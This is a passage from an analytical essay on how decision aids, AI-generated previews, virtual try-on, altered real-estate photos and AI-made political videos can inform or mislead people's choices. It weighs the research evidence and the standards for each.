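- **Funding** (essential). The aid must report "where the money came from" for its development, clearly and in plain language. Taking no money from anyone who stands to gain or lose by patients' choices is only an enhancing criterion.
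- **Probabilities** (enhancing). The aid should describe good and bad outcomes, "including the chances they [may] happen, if reliable estimates are available".
- **Patient stories.** None of the 71 criteria mentions them. The 2005 checklist had asked for stories that "represent a range of positive and negative experiences". It also asked developers to document patients' informed consent and to report any "financial or other reason why patients decided to share their story".

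Surprisingly, a tool could apparently meet every qualifying and essential criterion without giving any probabilities, unless "complete" is read as requiring them. The 2025 vote also moved the criterion on describing uncertainty from essential to enhancing. There may be a good reason for this, since many medical decisions lack reliable figures and a strict rule would exclude aids for all of them. But a scene without numbers shows only one possible outcome, whereas a booklet would still list the others.

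The word "balanced" is also less precise than it looks. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, a 2013 review for the standards, noted that guidelines barely explained what balance was or how to assess it. The 2005 checklist included equal detail in things like fonts, order and the display of statistics. These are easy to check in a booklet, but it is harder to judge whether two films of equal length are balanced if one has better lighting and a more likeable actor.

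The last of the qualifying criteria comes closest to describing a preview. A developer can meet it either by asking patients which features matter most to them or by describing "what it is like to experience the consequences of options". The 2005 wording was about helping patients "imagine" those effects. So the standards were meant to help patients picture their futures, which a preview does more directly than a paragraph can.

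### What decision aids achieve

In 2024, Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research, published *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, its latest review of these aids. The review covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 adults. Most of the trials compared an aid with general information or with nothing. The table gives the main results.

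| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | 95% confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 |
| Informed choice that matched the person's values | 1.75 times as many people | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 |
| Left the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 |
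| Regret about the decision | 1.2 points lower (not significant) | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher | 22 |

The second and third rows cover the two conditions for a preview to inform a choice, which are more accurate beliefs and a decision based on the person's own values. If 30 of every 100 patients had an accurate idea of the risks under usual care, about 58 would have one after using an aid. The evidence on values is weaker. Only a tenth of the trials measured whether choices matched patients' values, and Cochrane's reviewers have moderate confidence in that result.

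The aids don't seem to push people towards one option overall. Cheng, Bansback and colleagues (2023), in *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries*, pooled 58 trials and found that people who used an aid were about as likely to choose the more invasive treatment as people who didn't (risk ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.04). This is consistent with the aids informing people, because individual choices can change without changing the overall share. If ten patients decide against surgery after using an aid and ten others decide in favour of it, the share choosing surgery stays the same even though twenty people have changed their minds.

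A good aid can still shift choices towards one option on average. If most patients overestimate what an operation can do, accurate information should lead fewer of them to choose it, and the effects that Cheng and colleagues found did vary with the type of surgery. A big shift towards one option is therefore a reason to look closely at an aid, but not proof that the aid distorts the choice.

### Certification and AI-written aids

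The standards are voluntary, but some authorities have built on them. Washington State has certified decision aids since 2016, and its law gives doctors who use a certified aid some protection if a patient later claims they weren't properly informed. Its *Patient Decision Aid Certification Criteria* (2016) are close to the IPDAS list and also allow descriptions that help patients "imagine" the effects of each option. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service, published a standards framework in 2021. Developers can use it to assess their own aids, so it is more a checklist than a licence. NICE has also included decision aids in its clinical guidelines, according to Cochrane's *Transforming healthcare*.

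Aids made with generative AI are at an early stage. The viewpoint article *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) discusses possible uses for patients, carers and clinicians but does not report a trial. *Prioritizing Equity in Design and Implementation of Consumer-Facing Digital Resources* (2026) suggests that language models could make health information easier to read and help people reflect on their values. It also warns that there is "limited evidence to guide equitable design and implementation".

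*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (2026) describes a working system for young people with this joint disease, which begins in childhood. A language model uses a patient's preferences and clinical data to produce up to two personalised drug plans. The researchers evaluated the system with paediatric rheumatologists, patients and a second AI system acting as a judge. This was a feasibility study, so it can't show whether patients end up with treatment that suits them better.

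The design also doesn't quite fit the standards. A conventional aid lists the options and lets the patient narrow them down, but this system narrows them to two before she sees anything. It therefore makes part of the choice for her, based on the model's interpretation of what she said she wanted. That may be sensible when there are a dozen drugs and a doctor is present to mention the others.

Decision aids have used older kinds of AI for longer. Twelve of the 58 trials that Cheng and colleagues reviewed tested aids that used some form of AI, and five of those aids used it to predict how patients would fare after surgery. Most AI-generated previews don't include such a prediction.

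### Two minutes of advanced dementia

People with advanced dementia can't decide about their own treatment, so doctors encourage patients to state their wishes while they still can. Most patients have to do this without ever having seen advanced dementia up close. *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia* (Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a film would help.

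The researchers recruited 200 people aged 65 or over from four clinics in the Boston area. An interviewer read each of them a description of advanced dementia as an incurable illness in which people can't communicate understandably, walk without help or feed themselves. About half then watched a two-minute film with the same narration. It shows one patient, an 80-year-old woman according to Harvard Gazette's *Video can help patients make end of life decisions* (2009). She doesn't respond when people try to talk to her. She is then pushed in a wheelchair and fed pureed food.

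The interviewer then described three goals of care and asked which one the participant would want in that condition. Life-prolonging care includes resuscitation and intensive care. Limited care includes hospital treatment and antibiotics but not resuscitation or intensive care. Comfort care only relieves symptoms. Six weeks later, a researcher called the participant and asked again.

| | Description only (106 people) | Description and film (94 people) |
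|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 68 (64%) | 81 (86%) |
| Limited care | 20 (19%) | 8 (9%) |
| Life-prolonging care | 15 (14%) | 4 (4%) |
| Uncertain | 3 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Changed their preference within six weeks | 27 of the 94 reached (29%) | 5 of the 84 reached (6%) |

The film raised the share choosing comfort care by 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 34). *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* lists an earlier study of healthy middle-aged people, in which the share rose from 50% before the film to 89% after it.

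Some of the extra stability in the film group is automatic. If nearly everyone in a group gives the same answer, most of them will repeat it even if they answer at random in those proportions. Volandes and colleagues allowed for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the film group, 94% of participants gave the same answer twice. The published kappa of 0.79 implies that about 72% would have done so by chance, since (0.94 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.79. In the other group, 71% gave the same answer twice, and the kappa of 0.35 implies that about 56% would have done so by chance. The film group's preferences were therefore more stable, even after correcting for chance.

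One weakness of the study affects all of these numbers. Angelo Volandes, who led it, filmed and edited the video, was one of the two interviewers, and made the follow-up calls himself, so he knew who had seen the video. Volandes and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias, but note that trials of end-of-life decisions have seldom blinded interviewers, and say they used a fixed script to limit the problem. The bias could explain some of the 22-point difference, but probably not all of it.

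### Whether the film informed its viewers

The best argument for the film is that it shows what is typical. Nearly everyone with advanced dementia has the three disabilities in the film, because those disabilities define the stage, whereas graduation day is an unusual day in a nurse's life. Ten dementia specialists reviewed the film's content, and nobody directed the patient or her family. Viewers also learned from it, averaging 4.5 correct answers on five true-or-false questions, compared with 3.8 for people who had only heard the description.

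Volandes and colleagues argue that steadier preferences suggest "a more accurate reflection of patients' values and wishes". If the film had worked by briefly upsetting people, many of them should have changed their minds once the feeling passed, but only five did. This is good evidence against a passing emotional effect but weaker evidence that the viewers were right, because a vivid false impression can also last six weeks. The patient who watched the colostomy film that showed no leaks might have held to his decision just as firmly.

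The knowledge test has a similar limit. Its questions covered whether advanced dementia is curable and whether people with it can communicate, recognise their family, walk and feed themselves. The film shows most of this. They didn't cover how long people live in this state, how often resuscitation works, or whether the patients seem distressed.

The most serious gap in the videos is that they don't show how the patients feel. Researchers learned that people without a colostomy underrate life with one by asking people who have one. They can't do the same for advanced dementia, because people who have it can no longer fill in a questionnaire. A viewer sees a woman who doesn't answer and has to guess whether she is suffering, content or barely aware. A different two-minute clip, perhaps of the same woman calm while someone brushes her hair, might represent her life just as accurately and lead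 to a different guess.

Volandes and colleagues concede that "videos can be manipulated to favour a particular perspective", and that they tested only one film of one white woman. Participants in better health were more likely to choose comfort care, but they also had more education and better health literacy. Their health may have had little to do with their choice, so this result isn't clear evidence of the underrating problem.

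How much this matters depends on what the viewer cares about. One person may not want doctors to prolong her life once she can't recognise her children, however content she might be. She can learn most of what she needs to know from the two-minute film. Another may want to live as long as she isn't suffering. The film could distort her choice, because it gives a strong impression of whether she would be suffering but no information about it.

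The film also shows the condition rather than a particular option. The condition is the same whichever care the viewer picks, and the film shows neither a resuscitation nor a death under comfort care. In one way that makes it fairer than a one-sided preview, because it doesn't promote any treatment. But participants only heard the three options described, and the first description said life-prolonging care aims to prolong life "at any cost". Both groups heard that phrase, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it would be hard to defend as neutral.

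The film probably did teach people what they would be unable to do, but nobody knows whether it misled them about what such a life is like. A third group watching a different but equally typical film would have helped test how much the result depended on which two minutes the makers chose to show. That choice would hardly matter if 86% of this group had also chosen comfort care, but it would account for much of the effect if the figure had dropped towards 64%.

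### The later trials

If the film works by showing people something they can't picture, it should do little for those who have already seen advanced dementia. A trial in 64 nursing homes comes close to testing this. Its participants were the relatives and others who made decisions for 402 residents with advanced dementia. In half of the homes, these proxies watched a 12-minute video and then told the resident's care team what level of care they preferred. According to Healio's *Educational video does not affect dementia care* (2018), the video made no difference to care.

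This result is to be expected if the videos work by informing people, since most proxies had presumably watched the illness progress for years. But it could also be that many proxies already wanted comfort care, or that the homes were slow to act on what they heard. People can also tell a researcher what they would want without that changing what a nursing home does.

Mitchell, one of the researchers behind the 2009 trial, led a much larger one with Volandes and colleagues, reported in *Advance Care Planning Video Intervention Among Long-Stay Nursing Home Residents* (2020). Staff at 119 nursing homes were to show residents and families a choice of five short films, while another 241 homes carried on as usual. The programme did not reduce hospital transfers. However, staff often failed to show the films, so the result reflects how nursing homes carried out the programme more than the effect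 of watching them.

A third trial, described in *Enhancing shared and surrogate decision making for people living with dementia*, had a better result. The families of 302 residents either watched an 18-minute video and then had a structured meeting with the care team, or did neither. After nine months, or when the resident died, 88% of the first group felt that they and the staff agreed on the goals of care, compared with 71% of the second. The meeting may well account for most of the difference.

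The most striking result since 2009 comes from a trial of 246 hospital patients with advanced heart failure. Of those who received a six-minute video and a checklist, 68% decided against resuscitation, compared with 35% of those who only heard a description. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* also reports better knowledge in the video group. These patients knew what heart failure felt like, so a healthy person's mistaken picture of illness can't explain the difference. But their video described the goals of care, not the illness, so the trial doesn't show whether the dementia film misled anyone.

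### Why the standards dropped patient stories

The dementia film resembles a patient story, and the people who write the standards for decision aids have never been comfortable with such stories. *Developing a quality criteria framework for patient decision aids* (2006) reports that they kept 74 of the 83 criteria proposed for the first set, but only two of the five on stories.

*Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?*, a 2013 review for the standards, explains some of the unease. The reviewers found 13 studies that compared aids with and without a patient's story. In all 13, people who saw a story made different judgments or decisions from those who didn't. But people learned just as much without a story, provided the two versions contained similar information, although stories may help people remember what they read. The reviewers found it unclear whether stories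 make decisions better informed.

Later evidence has not removed the worry. A story placed beside statistics can lead people to neglect the statistics, and people seem to give a story about the same weight whether it comes from a neutral website or from campaigners. Still, *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) lists personal stories among the 11 subjects the collaboration keeps under review, so it hasn't dismissed them.

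Patients like stories, and some developers have looked for a safer way to use them. *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template* describes a template for people with a genetic risk of cancer. The developers included optional stories about how people made their decision rather than how it turned out. They added pictures of the narrators to make the stories seem more real, but then worried that users would follow the narrator they felt closest to, and considered using neutral drawings instead.

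A future-self avatar is about as far from a neutral drawing as a developer can get, and it narrates how the decision turned out.

### A generated preview against the criteria

Suppose a company remakes the dementia film so that every viewer sees her own aged face on the patient. The table compares this kind of generated preview with the main IPDAS criteria, except those for screening tests.

| Criterion | Can a generated preview meet it? |
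|---|---|
| *Qualifying* | |
| Describes the condition, the decision and the target audience | Yes, with a few lines of text |
| Lists the options, including doing nothing | Only if the system adds options the user didn't ask about |
| Describes benefits and harms | Only if the maker insists on both |
| Asks what matters most, or describes what the consequences are like | Yes, even if the description is wrong |
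| *Essential* | |
| Uses the best available evidence, with complete citations | For the outcome, yes; for the invented details, no |
| Describes how potential users helped to develop it | Yes |
| Shows good and bad features in a balanced way | Not in a single scene; a set of scenes could |
| Reports who paid for its development | Yes |
| Gives a production date and an update policy | For the system, yes; the standards are silent on each new preview |
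| *Enhancing* | |
| Gives the chances of each outcome | Only with numbers beside the scene, or many scenes in proportion |
| Undecided patients found it balanced | For the samples they saw, but not for the next user's preview |
| Gives the source of personalised evidence | For risk figures, yes; the standards are silent on personalised pictures |
| *Stories (2005 checklist)* | |
| Represents a range of good and bad experiences | Yes, if the system also generates the bad ones |
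| Documents the patient's consent | No patient lived the story, so there is nobody to ask |

A developer can fix most of the failures by adding the missing options, putting numbers on the screen and disclosing the funding, but can't supply evidence for invented details. A system can draw on good data for the chance that someone with dementia will lose her speech, but it has no source to cite for the room she sits in or the look on her face. The developer could reduce the problem by leaving such details out, but the preview would lose much of what makes it feel personal.

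The fourth row shows a weakness in the standards, not in the preview. An AI system can meet that criterion with a fluent description of an experience nobody has had. This risk was small when all the authors were people who had to interview patients or read research.

The standards also barely cover content that differs for every user. They call for the source of personalised risk estimates, a criterion that voters added in the latest version, but otherwise assume a fixed product. Someone who certifies a booklet knows what every patient will read. With a generated film, two women with the same prognosis could see different scenes, one of a sunny room with visitors and the other of a dim room with none. Each scene might pass as a fair picture of the illness, so if the system tended to show richer users the sunny room, only someone who compared many previews would see the bias.

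A fixed film is open to criticism because many people can watch the same version. Pallimed's *Pall-Pourri* (2009), written for palliative-care professionals, told readers that they could watch the dementia film alongside the free article. Anyone who thought the woman was not typical could say so and point to the shot. But when a generated version shows the viewer herself, she may be the only person who ever watches it, and if she has never met anyone with advanced dementia, she can't tell what is wrong with it.

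## Previews made by the seller: clothes on your body, furniture in an empty house

A shopper who sees a generated picture of herself in a coat can check it when the coat arrives a few days later. If the picture flattered her, she can usually send the coat back. Few other previews can be checked so quickly. Shops also record what people buy and return, so researchers can study many thousands of real purchases. But the preview usually comes from someone who wants to make the sale.

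### How virtual try-on works

Virtual try-on starts from two photographs, one of the shopper and one of the garment. The software typically finds the outline and pose of her body and blanks out the clothes she is wearing. An image model then fills the blank area with the new garment, copying its colour and cut and adding folds and shadows to suit her pose.

A photograph of a garment shows its colour, pattern and neckline, and roughly where the hem falls. It doesn't show how far the fabric stretches or whether a size 12 will close at the waist. The shopper's photograph doesn't show scale, since a short woman and a tall one can fill the same number of pixels. Without measurements of both the body and the garment, the system can't determine the fit. It will probably show the garment fitting, because people in fashion photographs mostly wear clothes that fit them.

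Google describes virtual try-on differently to merchants and shoppers. *About apparel virtual try-on*, its page for merchants, says the AI can "accurately display how a piece of clothing drapes, clings, stretches" on different bodies. Its help page for shoppers calls try-on a "vibe check" that doesn't guarantee fit, and tells them to choose a size from the size chart and reviews, whatever size the picture shows. Some of the difference may be because the merchants' page is about clothes shown on professional models, while the shoppers' page is about clothes shown on the user's own photograph. But shoppers can't tell from the picture which details, such as a smooth waistline, are guesses.

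Several large companies offered such tools by late 2026:

- **ChatGPT.** OpenAI added a "try on" button to listings for clothes and accessories, as Walk-Morris (2026) reports in *Virtual try on launches on ChatGPT*. The user takes or uploads a selfie and gets a picture of themselves wearing the product.
- **Google.** Shoppers can try on tops, bottoms and dresses from many retailers, and Google's (2025) instructions include shoes. In the US, a selfie is enough to generate a full digital version of the user.
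- **Zara and Zalando.** Zara generates pictures of outfits on an avatar, while Zalando predicts fit from detailed body measurements and 3D scans of clothes, according to Baton Rouge Business Report's *Can AI finally solve the costly problem of online clothing returns?* (2026). eMarketer's *Retailers rely on virtual try-on to curb returns, boost conversions* says Zalando planned to offer try-on to all its customers, eight years after it began experimenting.
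- **Perplexity and Shopify.** The search company Perplexity has a tool for paying subscribers, and Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, has integrated one from a startup. Both appear in PYMNTS's *Retailers Bet on AI Fitting Rooms to Slash Costly Returns*.

Zalando's approach has the better claim to predict fit, because it starts from the sizes of real bodies and garments.

### The experiment on fit information

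The best-known field experiment predates generative try-on. For *The Value of Fit Information in Online Retail* (2018), Gallino and Moreno worked with a large online clothing retailer in Latin America. Shoppers created a virtual mannequin with their own measurements, hair and skin tone. The tool showed women's clothes on the mannequin and recommended a size.

The researchers ran two studies. Both began when a shopper clicked on a garment the tool could display, and access to the tool was random. The first study randomised by visit, so the same woman might have had the tool on Monday but not on Thursday, while the second randomised by customer.

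| Products sold in the second study | Without the tool | With the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garments the tool could display | 12,095 | 14,142 | +17% |
| Everything else | 302,955 | 371,242 | +23% |
| All products | 315,050 | 385,384 | +22% |

About 97% of the extra sales came from products that shoppers couldn't try on virtually. Gallino and Moreno attribute this to spillovers and loyalty, as shoppers who found the tool useful may have trusted the retailer more and bought other things. That is plausible, but sales rose less for the garments whose fit the tool could show, which should have gained most if the main benefit was better information about particular garments.

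The researchers tested whether customers with the tool bought more than half of the products, which is a fair test only if both groups had the same number of customers. If 55% of customers had the tool, that alone would produce the 22% increase. The test also treats each product as a separate decision, although one customer might buy six. In the appendix, the researchers call the increase significant in every category, but the figures for shoes (377 against 334) give a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.06.

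Returns fell too. Ferguson, Shang and Galbreth (2018), in *View from Academia*, report that the probability of a return fell by "about 5%", without saying whether they mean a relative reduction or percentage points. If customers return 40% of what they buy, a relative reduction of 5% would bring that to 38%, while a drop of five percentage points would bring it to 35%. They also report at least 25% less "home try-on", in which a customer orders a garment in several sizes and plans to send some back. The customers in that comparison seem to have chosen to use the tool, so some may have been more careful shoppers anyway.

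By the definition used here, these results are better evidence that the tool informed people than higher sales are. A preview that only made clothes look good would raise sales, but it would give people no reason to order fewer sizes.

The picture's contribution is less clear. The abstract of *The Value of Fit Information in Online Retail* lists the size recommendation among the ways the tool reduced uncertainty, and a shop can recommend a size in one line of text. *Fit prompts reduced returns in an apparel retail experiment* (Nordqvist, 2026) suggests that information about fit can reduce returns without a picture of the shopper. It describes a six-week randomised test covering 112,473 transactions that a machine-learning model had flagged as likely to end in a return. A prompt about fit cut returns by three percentage points, or 15.6%, which implies a fall from about 19% to 16%. The researchers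 found no evidence of harm to sales or customer satisfaction.

Size advice may also help sales. In randomised tests at Zalando, it led shoppers to add items to their baskets 4% more often, according to MarketingNews' *Cómo utiliza Zalando la IA para personalizar la experiencia de compra* (2026).

In *Want Customers to 'TRY IT ON'?*, Xiong reports that virtual fitting rooms increased sales and satisfaction and reduced returns. But a personalised version did better than an impersonal one only when the shop didn't also show the usual promotional photographs. Xiong concludes that a retailer who wants more sales should replace those photographs with personalised images. That may be good advice for the retailer, but the shopper would lose a photograph of the real garment on a real person, her best way to check the preview.

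### Make-up and sofas

Shops also use augmented reality to show make-up on a shopper's face or a sofa in her living room. In *Augmented reality in retail and its impact on sales* (2022), Tan, Chandukala and Reddy studied its use in the mobile app of an international cosmetics retailer. Using the feature was associated with higher sales of less popular brands, expensive products and products with narrow appeal. The association was stronger for customers new to buying online or to the type of product. They write in *Top 4 Uses of Augmented Reality in Retail* (2021) that the overall effect "appears to be small".

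Tan and colleagues argue that the feature works by reducing uncertainty, since it seems to help most when shoppers know least. But uncertain shoppers are probably also the easiest to sway, as the experiments on imagining an option suggest. If someone has no firm view of an unfamiliar lipstick, a flattering picture could raise sales as much as an accurate one. Sales figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Shoppers also chose whether to use the feature, so some of its association with sales may reflect interest they already had.

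*Augmented reality and spatial fit uncertainty in online retailing* (Pfaff and Spann, 2025) uses sales from a Western European home-interior retailer that closed its shops for four weeks in spring 2020. Before the closure, a customer could look at a sofa in the showroom and then order it online, so nobody could tell whether the showroom or the website had persuaded her. During the closure, she had only the website. Online sales of larger products with augmented reality rose, and the gain persisted after the shops reopened. The retailer chose which products got the feature, so this isn't a randomised experiment, but the contrast with smaller products makes sense. Seeing a sofa projected at its true size helps a customer judge whether it will fit, which is hard to do from a list of dimensions.

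Baymard's usability researchers found that projecting furniture into a room often makes shoppers doubt whether it is suitable and put off the purchase. They advise shops to invest in better product images instead. For the buyer, though, that doubt could be the most useful thing about the preview, since it is much better to find out that a sofa is too big for the room before it arrives. Pfaff and Spann also mention retailers' concern that an untidy room will make the furniture in it look worse, but most people's rooms are slightly untidy, so the preview may be more realistic for it.

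### The thin evidence on generative try-on

Most results from generative systems come from the companies that sell them. *Fitting the future* (2026), by Menzel and Rascher of Google Cloud and the German fashion retailer Breuninger, describes a six-week test during the 2025 Christmas season. Shoppers could upload a selfie and see themselves in the clothes. Those who did were more likely to buy, and contributed more profit, than those who didn't. The article gives no figures for either result and doesn't mention returned items.

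Menzel and Rascher call this an A/B test, which normally compares people who were offered a feature with people who were not. Comparing users with non-users gives much weaker evidence, because keen shoppers are more likely to use the feature. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 visitors are keen and 30% of them buy, while only 3% of the other 900 do, and try-on has no effect on whether anyone buys. If half of the keen visitors and a tenth of the others use it, about 12.6% of users buy, compared with 4.6% of non-users. The feature would appear to almost triple sales even though it had no effect on them.

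Breuninger's version also launched without support for physical fit and sizing, which the company plans to add later. Menzel and Rascher say it builds "style confidence", helping customers feel sure about a purchase before they make it, but as with the women at the Royal Marsden, that confidence may be mistaken.

The evidence on returns is no clearer. PYMNTS reports that the British retailer ASOS cut its return rate by 1.6 percentage points, partly through experiments with try-on, and that Zara's try-on helped reduce orders of the same item in several sizes. But Zara introduced try-on alongside fees for returning online orders, and fees alone discourage such orders. No platform had published a reduction in returns due to try-on alone.

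Generated pictures can also attract buyers to clothes that don't exist yet. *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025) describes a system that designs fashion items and generates pictures of them on digital models, with no prototype or photography. The AI-generated items got 15.6% more clicks than human-designed items in the same shops, and shoppers were 17.3% more likely to buy them. The designs differed as well as the pictures, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures, though the researchers partly credit the more attractive pictures. Nobody could compare a picture with the product until the first garment had been made.

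### Why returns are a useful check

A buyer who can return a product sees it while she still remembers the picture, and she can reverse her decision at some cost to the seller. Most previews lack these conditions. In the United States, customers returned 19.3% of online purchases in 2025, according to industry figures that PYMNTS cites. Gallino says in Tuck School of Business' *The Value of Certainty* that the rate is 40 or 50% for many online retailers. He thinks the savings from fewer returns are worth at least as much to a seller as the extra sales.

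Research on augmented reality suggests that the check can detect a bad preview. *The Influence of Augmented Reality on Consumers' Product Returns in Online Retailing* (Hayati, Chen and Everdingen, 2025) combined existing data with two laboratory experiments. Previews that showed a product's size accurately could reduce returns, while inaccurate ones inflated expectations and had mixed results. According to the Marketing Science Institute's *Use Augmented Reality (AR) to Reduce Product Returns, Not Patronage*, disappointed customers may also conclude that the seller used the technology to deceive them, and buy less from the brand in future.

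Whether the check also restrains the seller depends on who pays for returns. Suppose a flattering preview raises orders from 1,000 to 1,100 but also raises the return rate from 20% to 25%. Customers keep 825 items instead of 800 and return 275 instead of 200, so the preview produces three extra returns for every extra item kept. If the seller earns £20 on each item kept, its profit depends on the cost of a return:

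| Cost of each return to the seller | Profit with the plain photograph | Profit with the flattering preview |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | £14,000 | £13,750 |
| £5 | £15,000 | £15,125 |
| Nothing, because the customer pays | £16,000 | £16,500 |

If each return costs the seller £10, it is better off dropping the preview, but below about £6.70 it profits from misleading people. A return fee therefore makes the cost of returns a weaker deterrent, because customers keep more clothes they dislike and each remaining return costs the shop less. The deterrent is weaker still when a misleading picture comes from another company, such as ChatGPT's maker or Google, because the retailer normally pays for the return.

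Returns also reveal only the errors that lead someone to buy. If a preview wrongly puts a shopper off a coat, she never orders it, so nobody learns that it would have suited her. A retailer could find out by sending a few shoppers the clothes they had rejected on screen, but it has little reason to.

Most previews don't get even a flawed check. A patient who dislikes her new nose can't return it, and if she has a second operation, she goes through the pain again and often pays for the surgery. Someone who retrains as a nurse on the advice of a future-self avatar may need ten years to find out that the advice was wrong, and by then the avatar's maker may no longer exist. Unlike a shopper, who can order a different coat, she will never see how the other career would have gone.

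### Furniture in an empty house

Estate agents have long furnished empty houses to help buyers imagine living there. AI image editors can now add furniture to a photograph in seconds. They can also repaint the walls, turn a brown lawn green or remove a power line from the view.

Buyers use furniture to judge how big a room is, so added furniture can mislead them even when they know it isn't part of the sale. The augmented reality in Pfaff and Spann's study projects a product at its real size, while an image editor only has to make a picture that looks right. If it draws a double bed at four fifths of its true size, a cramped bedroom looks comfortable, and no object in the picture is obviously false.

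Buyers can't return a house as they can clothes. Most visit before they commit, so viewings partly take the place of returns, but the burden of a misleading picture falls mainly on the people who made the trip. The agent may still gain, because some visitors will like the house anyway. Someone buying from another city may not visit at all.

California's Assembly Bill 723, in force since 1 January 2026, is aimed at this problem. It applies to real estate brokers, salespeople and anyone acting for them who advertises a property for sale. If they use a digitally altered image, they must put a reasonably conspicuous statement on or beside it saying that it is altered. They must also give access to the original, for example through a link or QR code.

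The law covers images in which someone has used editing software or AI to add, remove or change elements of the property. Its examples include furniture, appliances, flooring, walls, paint colour and landscaping, and things outside the property, such as utility poles and the view from a window. It exempts common adjustments such as lighting, colour correction, straightening and cropping, as long as they don't change how the image represents the property.

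That condition matters, because cropping can hide a motorway as effectively as AI can erase one. An agent can also keep the motorway out of the photo by pointing the camera the other way, since the law regulates alterations and not the choice of what to photograph. The law doesn't cover rentals or owners who sell without an agent. A wilful breach of the state's real estate law is a misdemeanour, and the state can also suspend or revoke an agent's licence.

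Advertising regulators can go further and object to the impression itself. In 2021 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority ruled against Instagram posts for two tanning brands because influencers had used beauty filters that changed their skin tone and so exaggerated what the product could do. The rulings came before today's image generators, but the reasoning applies well to them. A generated picture that shows a better tan than the product can give still exaggerates the product's effect, even if it is labelled "made with AI".

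### Whether a label undoes the impression

California's approach relies on buyers correcting for what they have been told, and experiments on corrections give some reason to doubt that they will do so fully. In *Explicit Warnings Reduce but Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2010), Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang gave people a written account of an event and later retracted part of it. People kept using the retracted information in their reasoning. A specific warning about this tendency reduced the effect, and adding an alternative explanation reduced it further, but neither eliminated it.

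Generated video seems to have a similar influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many viewers who were warned that the video was fake still relied on the confession when judging guilt, including some who believed the warning.

Research on labelling retouched fashion photographs is no more encouraging. In *Labels to Prevent the Detrimental Effects of Media on Body Image* (2020), Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers reviewed the experiments and found little support for campaigners' hope that labels would stop such images from making viewers unhappy with their own bodies. A viewer can know that software altered a model's waist and still compare her own waist with it.

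None of this research is about houses, and a buyer has more reason to correct her impression than a volunteer judging a stranger's guilt. A label may also work better for some details than others. A buyer who is told that the furniture is virtual can easily disregard the sofa, but the impression that the room is large is harder to disregard.

The link to the original photograph is therefore probably the more useful half of the Californian rule. It gives the buyer something to replace the altered picture with, much as the alternative explanation did in the 2010 experiment. But it helps only if she opens it, and the law allows the altered picture to come first. A property website could test whether that matters by randomly showing some buyers the staged picture with a label, others the staged and original pictures side by side, and the rest only the original. Before and after a visit, each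 buyer would estimate the room's size and say how much she would pay for the house.

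## Showing voters a future: election advertisements and streets without cars

Unlike a house buyer, who can usually visit before committing, a voter can't see the country as it would be under each candidate. After the election, she will see only one of those possible futures. Campaigns have always described these futures, and they can now use AI to generate pictures of them.

### A second Biden term in thirty seconds

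About an hour after President Joe Biden announced his re-election bid on 25 April 2023, the Republican National Committee (RNC) released a 30-second video imagining his second term. Anchorage Daily News' *Republicans counter Biden’s reelection bid announcement with dystopian, AI-aided video* (2023) describes the scenes. A voice asks, "What if the weakest president we've ever had were reelected?" China then invades Taiwan. Shuttered shops appear while viewers hear that 500 regional banks have closed. Large numbers of migrants cross a river, and troops stand outside San Francisco, which is closed because of crime and fentanyl.

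Small white text in the upper left corner disclosed that the RNC had built the video "entirely with AI imagery". CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, called it the first national campaign advertisement of its kind and credited the RNC with being open about using AI.

The Democratic National Committee replied that the Republicans had to make up images because "they can't argue with President Biden's results". Some Republican ad makers also disliked the video, and one said real footage would have been stronger. A Republican strategist quoted by MediaPost thought it was effective because it played on fears about crime and the economy. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said it presented its scenes as hypothetical, but its label could have been more prominent. Within days, the Democratic congresswoman Yvette Clarke introduced a bill to make political ads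 disclose AI content, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Making Politics Easier, Cheaper and a Lot More Dangerous* (2023). Nobody seems to have measured whether the video changed any votes.

A voter needs to know how much more likely each crisis is under one president than under the other. Suppose the chance that China invades Taiwan within four years is 5% under Biden and 4% under his opponent. Re-electing Biden would then add one percentage point to the risk. A film of the invasion would look the same if the figures were reversed.

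Voters also can't check an attack of this kind if the party behind it wins, because the rival never serves the term it depicts. They can check a winning party's preview of its own time in office against what happens. Biden withdrew in July 2024 and Donald Trump won the election, so nobody will ever be able to check the RNC's forecast.

### The film of a rebuilt Gaza

In February 2025, President Trump suggested moving Palestinians out of Gaza, at least temporarily, and turning it into the "Riviera of the Middle East". Two film-makers in the United States, Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, were trying out an AI video tool and finished a film of the idea two days later, according to NBC10 Boston's *‘Trump Gaza' AI video creators*. It includes a giant golden statue of Trump, bearded dancers in bikinis and dollar bills raining down on children. They meant it as satire, although Vromen also saw some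 merit in the proposal. About three weeks later, Trump posted the film on Truth Social and Instagram without a caption or credit.

The film showed the supposed result of a policy, though it was not an election advertisement. Its meaning depended heavily on who was showing it, since it was a joke among the makers' friends but could pass for a promise on the president's account. In remarks published by The Independent, Avital similarly said that satire depends on "what context you bring to it".

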